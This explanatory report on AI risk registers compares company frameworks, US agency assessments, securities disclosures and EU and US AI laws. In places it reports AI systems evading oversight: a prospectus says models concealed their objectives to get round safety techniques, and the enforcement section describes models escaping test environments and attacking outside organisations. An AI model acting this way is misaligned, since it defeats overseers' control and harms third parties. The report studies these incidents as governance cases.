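Anthropic also sets dated goals for its controls. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside attempts. Few frameworks give a control both a deadline and a test. This test compares two ways of finding jailbreaks, though, and doesn't measure how many may remain.

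In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomed the new reports but pointed out that these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. On balance, they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI kept its main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in force and added a second document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. Much as in the British hazard log, it also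 records why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning and trigger a review.

The new documents do more to explain why a company accepts a risk, but neither company has set a numerical limit on the risk it will accept. OpenAI's new definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its section on accepting risk gives no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. The company relies on tiers of model capability and on "holistic judgment" about the evidence. The tables of tiers have columns for descriptions and examples but none for the safeguards that each tier requires. There are no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, for which OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

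### Seventeen US government assessments

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and hospitals, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, then checked them for six basic activities and published the results as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

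| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | None fully |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match the strategies to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Nearly every agency listed both risks and controls, but none fully matched the controls to the risks. One assessment covered risks from using AI to run network infrastructure and mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable, but named none. Another identified controls for attacks that use AI, but did not specify which control addressed which attack. Only one of the 17 assessments included the likelihood of its risks. GAO did not reveal which sectors its findings concerned because the assessments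 are sensitive.

The agencies said that they had only 90 days, that AI was changing quickly, and that there was little data on how their sectors used it or what had gone wrong. Most had also followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that omitted the likelihood of a risk, its level, and a match between risks and controls. The template is probably the most important cause, because its omissions are the same as the gaps GAO found. Officials mostly filled in the template and added little to it, whereas most Hugging Face developers who had a risk section left it blank.

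GAO adds that agencies could not fully match controls to risks because they had not yet evaluated the level of risk. That seems only partly right, because an official can record that a backup system protects against a failed AI controller without knowing how often the controller fails. Someone needs to know the level of risk at the next step, to judge whether one backup system is enough.

None of GAO's six checks concerns an owner, a limit or a reason for accepting the remaining risk, so an assessment that passed all six would still be incomplete by the standard of a hazard log. The agencies have a partial excuse, because they oversee whole sectors, and the companies and local authorities that run the power stations and waterworks have to operate most of the controls. An agency could still name the type of operator responsible for each control.

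DHS issued a better template in August 2024. It asked agencies to match controls to particular uses of AI and to express some aspects of risk as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk, and DHS agreed to fix this and promised new guidance by the end of March 2025. In January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due, President Trump revoked the order that had required them. In March, another order led DHS to pause its wider infrastructure programme for a review. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS's estimated completion date had moved to March 31, 2027.

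### Adding up the risks

The sector assessments were meant partly to show DHS the risks that cut across sectors, but without likelihoods, DHS had little basis for combining them. Better numbers would help, but deciding whether the total risk is acceptable would still not be easy. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often have no stated criteria for accepting them together.

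Suppose that a model carries 20 separate risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and that the company's limit is 1% for each. All 20 pass. If they are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The British defence rules guard against this by also requiring a check on the total.

The 18% figure holds only if the risks are independent, and AI risks often won't be. If one filter guards against both biological and cyber misuse, a jailbreak that defeats it exposes the company to both at once. At one extreme, if all 20 accidents share a single cause, the chance of any accident in a year falls to 1%, but all 20 would happen together. At the other, if no two can happen in the same year, the chance of an accident is 20%. The average is 0.2 accidents a year in every case, so a register that records only averages can't distinguish a steady run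 of single accidents from a rare catastrophe. To tell them apart, the team has to know which risks share a cause or a control. Some of that information is in the hazard log's accident sequences but missing from a list of risk categories.

The harms also differ in kind. A single model may contribute to financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from a weapon, discrimination against job applicants and a slow loss of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues describe one way to combine risks, a weighted sum in which each risk counts according to its importance. To set the weights, someone has to decide how many unfair rejections count as much as one death, and many people would refuse to do that. The total also hides details a decision-maker needs, such as whether it comes from one severe risk or dozens of minor ones.

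Another method is to accept a risk if the organisation has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This works reasonably well when the harms are alike, as when a railway accepts slightly more danger at one crossing because it has removed more at another, but badly when a developer offsets a higher risk of weapons misuse with less toxic language. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For severe harms it probably should, because otherwise a company could exceed any limit by improving something unrelated. A limit on total risk would still be needed, since the 20 risks above would all pass this rule.

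Risks also add up across companies. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with a baseline such as the models competitors already offer. European transport regulation makes a similar comparison but requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so safety can't decline. A developer that instead allows itself a small increase in risk over its competitors raises the baseline for the next developer. If ten successive releases each add 10% to the risk of the one before, every company can call its own contribution small, but the final risk is about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

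Stelling and colleagues found such comparisons in several frameworks. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a dangerous model might not trigger it if a competitor's model was equally dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for some flexibility because a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to rivals with weaker safeguards. The same problem led Anthropic to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Aviation avoids much of this problem because the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A manufacturer therefore cannot relax its limit by pointing to a less careful competitor.

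## Why do organisations list risks without controls, and does it matter?

Hobbyists on Hugging Face, wealthy AI companies and federal agencies all leave out much the same things, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The evidence for the other likely causes varies widely in strength.

### Cost, power and missing remedies

Naming a control, like naming a risk, takes little effort, though putting the control in place can take months of engineering, or nurses whom a hospital needs elsewhere. Of the 17 federal assessments, 16 named some controls. The agencies had 90 days and a poor template, and they skipped the work of matching controls to risks. Effort therefore explains missing evidence and missing links between controls and risks better than it explains an empty control column.

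The people who identify a risk may also lack the budget or the authority to reduce it. This is plainly true when another organisation controls what needs to change. A federal agency can't rebuild a private power station's network, and someone who adapts a downloaded model can't filter the data its maker trained it on. The evidence from inside companies is mostly testimony. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That is one departing manager's account of a research team, so it is weak evidence of how often risk staff are in the same position.

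For some hazards, no working control exists. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a model can get round a control and nobody can measure how often, an organisation can't honestly record that the control works. But this can't explain most of the missing controls, because the risk that developers mention most on model cards is biased or toxic output, which they know how to test for and partly reduce.

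Finally, organisations may omit controls because a written control can be treated as a promise. If a company writes that it tests every model for biological misuse and then skips a test, its own document is evidence against it, and California can now penalise large developers that break their published frameworks. Fear of such consequences would explain why xAI changed "would" to "may" and why Google DeepMind stopped naming its internal councils, though neither company gave a clear reason. The best evidence for this motive comes from US securities law, where lawyers openly advise companies on what to leave out.

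### Why investors get a bare list

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish a section called "Risk Factors". The rule, which Deloitte and USC Marshall (2021) reproduce, requires them to disclose the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and "material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They don't have to name a control, an owner or a limit. Investors can manage without these because they can pay less for the shares or refuse to buy if they dislike the risks. A patient who writes to a hospital's chatbot has no comparable option and may never see the list of risks.

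Risk factors also protect the company. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company attached meaningful warnings to it. This "safe harbour" excludes initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public), but courts apply an older doctrine with a similar effect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls well-drafted risk factors an important defence against allegations of fraud.

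JD Supra's *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era* advises companies to avoid mitigating language when they warn of risks, because "but we're fine" disclaimers can undercut the legal protection that the warnings provide. Suppose an AI company forecasts that its sales will double, and warns that a safety incident could drive customers away. If an incident happens, the shares fall and investors sue, the company can reply that it warned them. If it had also said that its safeguards made an incident unlikely, the investors could argue that the reassurance cancelled the warning and, if the safeguards were weak, that the reassurance itself was misleading.

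The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, often pushes companies in the same direction. The accounting study *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) analyses 200 letters in which SEC staff criticised companies' risk factors. The staff asked for another risk in 57 letters, asked the company to remove "qualifying language" in 40, and asked it to drop a risk in only 7.

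The researchers then looked at 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on a company's warnings. Judges were less likely to find longer, less specific warnings inadequate. One judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola noted that the company's risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". The SEC, by contrast, was less likely to send a letter about risk factors to companies that used their industry's standard wording. This finding came from a sample of 33,725 annual reports, about 5% of which drew such a letter.

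These are correlations, and the court results cover only companies that investors had already sued. But the pattern makes sense, because a vague warning covers more possible disasters than a specific one. Companies seem to pay for this protection, since earlier research linked longer risk sections to a higher cost of capital.

In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to discourage long, generic lists of risks, and began to require a summary of at most two pages whenever the risk factor section exceeds fifteen pages (Gambro, Hobbs and Prindle, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Risk Factor Disclosure Requirements*). The largest companies' lists kept growing anyway, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

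A bare list also offers limited legal protection. White & Case's *Key Considerations for Updating 2024 Annual Report Risk Factors* cites four SEC enforcement actions over cybersecurity disclosures. In one, the SEC objected that companies had described risks as hypothetical despite knowing they had already happened.

### How Anthropic listed its risks

Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that they filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for its rival SpaceX.

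A typical entry names a danger and then describes how it could hurt the company's finances. Anthropic warns, for example, that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. It also warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. The website The State of AI had predicted that companies would present disasters as business costs, arguing that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial.

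Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Nolan called it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger. Both reactions are reasonable, because a sentence about the end of humanity is startling in a prospectus but very short compared with 93 pages on everything else.

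Anthropic describes many of its controls in its Risk Reports, so none of this shows that it lacks them. The filing is a bare list because its readers are investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, therefore asks for a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks AI poses to everyone else. Anthropic has a particular reason to consider the idea because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

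Chakravorti compared the filing with the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, a list of 103 entries built with the charity Oxfam. The filing mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, where people lose abilities they have handed over to a machine. Chakravorti created the register, so which gaps appear depends partly on Chakravorti's own judgement. The proposed remedy is more useful than the comparison. Companies would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it, which would tell readers what the control is and who owns it.

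### Blame and "fantasy documents"

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offered a broader explanation. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), he distinguished primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argued that organisations were devoting more and more of their effort to secondary risk.

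One of Power's examples was the university reference, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to check candidates instead. Each lecturer who wrote a cautious reference was acting sensibly, but together they made references nearly useless. Power expected auditors' reports to move towards standard forms with defensive wording too.

A hazard listed without a control fits this account well, since the organisation can later prove that it gave a warning and nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise. But Power was at least as worried about too many controls as about too few. He thought that staff who must document every process start to fear being caught out of compliance and lose sight of the danger. On his view, requiring an entry in every control field could get the fields filled without improving safety much.

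Power's argument rests on examples and on his reading, which he calls "impressionistic", of about twenty years of accountancy magazines. He doesn't measure how much effort goes into each kind of risk. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) later developed the idea that concern for reputation shapes what organisations pay attention to.

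Power also raises the objection that secondary risk *is* primary risk for a company whose main asset is its reputation. This applies to AI companies, which have good selfish reasons to prevent a disaster that everyone would trace to their model. Self-interest is a less reliable motive for preventing harms that nobody is likely to trace to them, such as a slow loss of skill among doctors.

*Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, describes documents with the opposite fault. Clarke called them "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that nobody has the experience or means to handle. Their main use is to persuade regulators and the public that someone is in control. The oil industry had such a plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the response barge was out of service, help arrived hours late, and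 crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Clarke's other cases included plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and to protect Americans in a nuclear war.

Clarke's evidence is a small set of detailed histories, chosen because the plans were so ambitious. The histories show how a fantasy document comes about, but not what share of plans are fantasies. These plans were full of controls, so anyone who fixes an incomplete register entry by writing down the first plausible-sounding measure may be creating another fantasy document.

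### Which harms have evidence behind them

The clearest documented effect is that developers pass the work to users. Open-source model documents leave most of the mitigations to them, but don't show how many users did this work or came to harm because they didn't.

Some evidence, mostly from outside AI, suggests that serious risks get lost among minor ones. Research cited in the 2018 accounting paper found that specific risk factors moved share prices more than vague ones and helped analysts judge a company's risk. Another study it cites found that investors had come to react less to newly disclosed risks. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The comparison is loose because an alert, unlike a register, interrupts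 a doctor at work.

A list of risks could plausibly give false reassurance, but the evidence conflicts. The court rulings suggest that even trained readers may take a long list as a sign of diligence. But in the RiskRAG experiment, developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading about its risks. Perhaps a list worries people who read it and reassures those who only know it exists, but neither the rulings nor the experiment tested this.

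OpenAI listed emotional reliance as a risk fourteen months before it announced a standard safety test for it. This shows a delay between knowing about a risk and acting on it, but not that the delay caused any harm.

### What to write when there is no control

The same OpenAI entry is also a good argument for publishing incomplete entries. Outside researchers learned from it about a danger before anyone had a proven remedy. If companies could publish only complete entries, OpenAI would have had to leave the danger out or invent a control for it, and both are worse than leaving the control blank. Staff would also learn not to report problems they couldn't solve.

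The trouble with a blank is that it can mean several things. The hospital with the symptom chatbot could replace it with a short statement that depends on the reason:

| Why the entry has no control | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked for one | "Controls not yet assessed. Software lead reports by 1 March. No advice on chest pain until then." |
| Nobody knows one that works | "No control known. Use suspended until review on 1 March." |
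| One exists but costs too much | "Nurse review of every chat rejected for the reasons below. Medical director accepts the risk." |
| Someone else has to supply it | "Needs error rates from the model's maker. No use for urgent symptoms until we have them." |

Writing "No control known" would preserve the honesty and the early warning, but patients also need to know whether the chatbot is still answering them. "Use suspended" would show that it is not. Suspension is also a strong control, because it ends patients' exposure to the risk.

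Suspending the system, however, would send the hospital's patients back to a less reliable telephone line. An organisation may therefore keep a system running without a control, but it should then record "use continues until 1 March", along with who decided this and why. If OpenAI had published such an entry about emotional reliance in August 2024, with a review tied to its planned study, outsiders could have challenged the decision.

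There needs to be a consequence for missing the review date, such as an automatic stop. Otherwise, the date can slip for years, as it has for the new federal guidance on sector assessments.

Staff may keep quiet about a hazard if naming it shuts down a whole product. Suspending only the affected use, such as advice on chest pain, gives them less reason to do so. Lawyers may still object to the entry "no control known". It describes the present, so a company can't break it as it could a promise, but a plaintiff can use it to prove that the company knew about the hazard. Anthropic warns its investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

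The maker of an open-weight model has to complete the risk register entry before release. Once others have downloaded the model, the maker cannot stop them from using it, even if it writes "use suspended" in the register.

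## What do AI laws and standards require beyond naming the risk?

A company that publishes a bare list of AI risks may be breaking the law, or may soon be, depending on what its system does, how large the company is and where it operates. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on managing AI risks, and the White House budget office has issued rules for federal agencies. Two voluntary standards cover similar ground. One is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for how organisations manage AI. All of them expect an organisation to identify its risks, but they differ on the rest of the entry:

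| Instrument | Control | Owner | Limit set in advance | Reason for accepting the remaining risk | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Yes, in order of preference | Staff duties, but no owner per risk | Test thresholds only | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Executives, for all severe risks together | Yes | Yes, in detail | A summary, if necessary |
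| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A description of the approach | No | Danger thresholds only | No | Yes |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | For high-priority risks | Documented roles | A general risk tolerance | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Yes | Documented roles | Yes | A manager's approval, without a stated reason | No |
| US rules for federal agencies | A fixed set of practices | The person who accepts the risk | No | Only for waivers | Summaries of waivers |

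The organisation chooses any limit or threshold shown in the table, whereas the American regulator sets such limits for aircraft.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or triage emergency patients. A hospital's symptom chatbot would probably count as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then adopt measures against those risks, and reassess when data from real use reveals new ones.

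Article 9 ranks controls much as ISO/IEC's guide to product safety does. Design changes come first, as far as technically feasible, and information for users comes last. On paper, this is stricter than the British ALARP test because Article 9 mentions technical feasibility but not cost.

The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 doesn't specify how to make that judgement or how much risk is too much. It does require tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider defines beforehand, and a careful provider could use these as its acceptance criteria. For most high-risk uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance. The results go into a technical file that authorities can demand but the public can't see.

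Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design or by supplying technical information. Read literally, this lets a provider leave out a hazard it does not know how to control, even though a buyer would badly want to know about it. The exclusion may be narrow in practice, since a provider could nearly always supply some information.

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it, mainly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated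 products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without complying until the provider significantly changes the design. AI products change often, so few providers are likely to benefit from this for long.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public hospitals, will have to write their own assessment of the effects on people's rights, also from 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until January 2027. These organisations will have to describe the likely harms, the people at risk, the human oversight, and what they will do if a harm occurs, but they won't have to set a limit on the harm they are willing to accept.

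### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have been subject to separate rules since August 2025, which the Omnibus did not delay. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but the Act gives little detail on how.

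The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, reproduces the relevant part as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

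The chapter comes closer to requiring a complete entry than any other instrument here. Under Commitment 4, a company defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model hasn't reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, individually and together, and why that method works. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company has to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

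The company must also leave a safety margin. If it decides that a model scoring 70% on a hacking test would be too dangerous to release with its present safeguards, it might set the limit at 60%. The ten-point margin allows for the three kinds of uncertainty that the chapter lists: the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, and attackers may find a way round the safeguards.

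The company chooses the tiers, the margin and the method. It may also estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", so it can comply without stating a probability. OpenAI's tiers, which have no numerical limit on risk, seem compatible with this part of the Code.

The Code is stronger on reasons for accepting risks. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. OpenAI's promise to record its reasons, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, closely matches this list. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send most of the report up to 15 working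 days late, but it must still send the justification on time. The company must revise the report if something undermines the justification, such as a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must generally also revise the report every six months.

The chapter assigns responsibility for risks to named roles, but it doesn't require one person for each risk. In its example arrangement, the executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. A separate executive, who must not run those businesses, monitors the risks, and a board committee oversees both. The owners have the power to change the product, and the monitoring executive is a check on their interest in releasing it. But a company can follow this arrangement without recording who is responsible for a particular control, such as the filter against questions about biological weapons.

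The AI Office normally receives the Model Report unredacted, but the public may see little of it, because the company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office gained the power to compel compliance on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. The AI Office can therefore overrule a company's decision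 to accept a risk, usually after the model is on the market, though it doesn't set the limit on acceptable risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With every new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

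Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and its review of those safeguards before a release. The list does not include a limit on residual risk or a reason for accepting it. The topic closest to ownership is "internal governance practices", which a company could describe without naming anybody.

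New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. After amendments in March 2026, it is nearly a copy of California's law, with a few important differences. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. In New York, a company must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It must also give officials three contacts for questions, but these people need not be responsible for any risk.

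In both states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A large developer that materially loosened its framework today, as xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in 2025, would have to give its reasons.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's 3% would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales.

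Both states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies another reason to keep their written promises vague. The EU's Code reduces this problem slightly by requiring measurable tiers.

A signatory of the EU's Code must explain to the regulator why it accepts a risk but may not have to tell the public. California requires companies to publish their documents but not to explain why they accept a risk. A company that follows both could therefore keep its reasons from the public.

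The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Voluntary standards and rules for federal agencies

NIST's framework is voluntary, and organisations may follow all or part of it. It recommends that they plan a response to each high-priority risk, by reducing, avoiding, transferring or accepting it. It also says executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk. NIST does not set a risk tolerance because it expects the right level to differ between organisations and uses.

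NIST wants the provider to document the residual risk to buyers and users. It argues that this makes the provider think harder about releasing the system and warns users about the risk. But it defines residual risk inconsistently, as whatever remains after treatment in one passage and as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" in another. An organisation that relied on the second definition might leave out a risk that its controls had only halved.

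ISO/IEC 42001 is more demanding, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable, choose controls and write a plan for putting them in place. "Designated management" must then approve the plan and accept the residual risks. Most of the other instruments don't give anyone the authority to accept risks. But a manager can approve a long list of residual risks with one signature, without writing down why each is tolerable. Certification of the management process doesn't mean the auditor agrees that the risks are acceptable.

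The White House Office of Management and Budget issued its current rules for federal agencies in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. The impact assessment must record who accepts the risk, which few model cards or company frameworks do.

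An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by determining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. This resembles the British hazard log, where a team that takes no action must justify it. But the second ground lets an agency put its operational needs ahead of people's safety, with no limit on the danger. An agency must also explain more when it skips a control than when it applies every control and accepts a large remaining risk.

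### One hazard under all the rules

Suppose that a large developer trains its own model and builds a symptom chatbot on it. It sells the chatbot to hospitals in France and to one that the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs. The company has signed the EU's Code, follows NIST's framework and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In its files is this entry:

*Chatbot may tell a patient having a heart attack to wait. Control: messages with listed danger signs go to a nurse. Residual risk: low. Acceptable.*

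The entry has a hazard and a control, but no control owner, risk owner or reason for accepting the risk. It could still satisfy Article 9, once that applies, if the company considered design changes first, tested the chatbot against a threshold set in advance, and documented the process. The threshold could require the rule to catch 70% of the emergencies the chatbot misses. Article 9 would not require the company to explain why missing the other 30% is tolerable.

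The EU's Code probably wouldn't add anything. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, and bad advice to individual patients is unlikely to qualify. The same goes for California and New York. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime such as a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot could give fatal advice to 60 patients in 60 separate conversations without meeting this test. The company can therefore publish a lawful framework that never mentions the hazard.

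Under NIST's framework, the company tells the hospitals that some emergencies will be missed. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has a rule that "low" risks are acceptable, and a manager signs a plan containing this entry and a hundred others. At the veterans' hospital, an official signs the impact assessment to accept the risk. Together, these documents contain a control, a test threshold and two signatures, but no reason why anyone should tolerate the missed emergencies.

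A separate supplier that built the chatbot on another company's model might also lack the figures it needs for its own risk register entry. Under the EU's Code, it can get the model's documentation within 14 days of asking. The standard form covers the model's design, training data, energy use and intended uses, but has no heading for risks or error rates.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

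The first real test concerns two sets of incidents from that summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safeguards, which in a risk register would mean revising the entry after an incident.

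Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It may also have trouble applying the AI Act, which exempts research, because both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. The Code covers development and internal use, but it is voluntary.

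Even where the law clearly applies, officials depend on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to check claims such as test results itself. The AI Office also has other sources. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models.

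California's law explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its models, so the research exemption isn't a problem there. But it defines reportable incidents narrowly. A model's attack on another company might not count unless somebody was hurt, the damage passed $1 billion, or the model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

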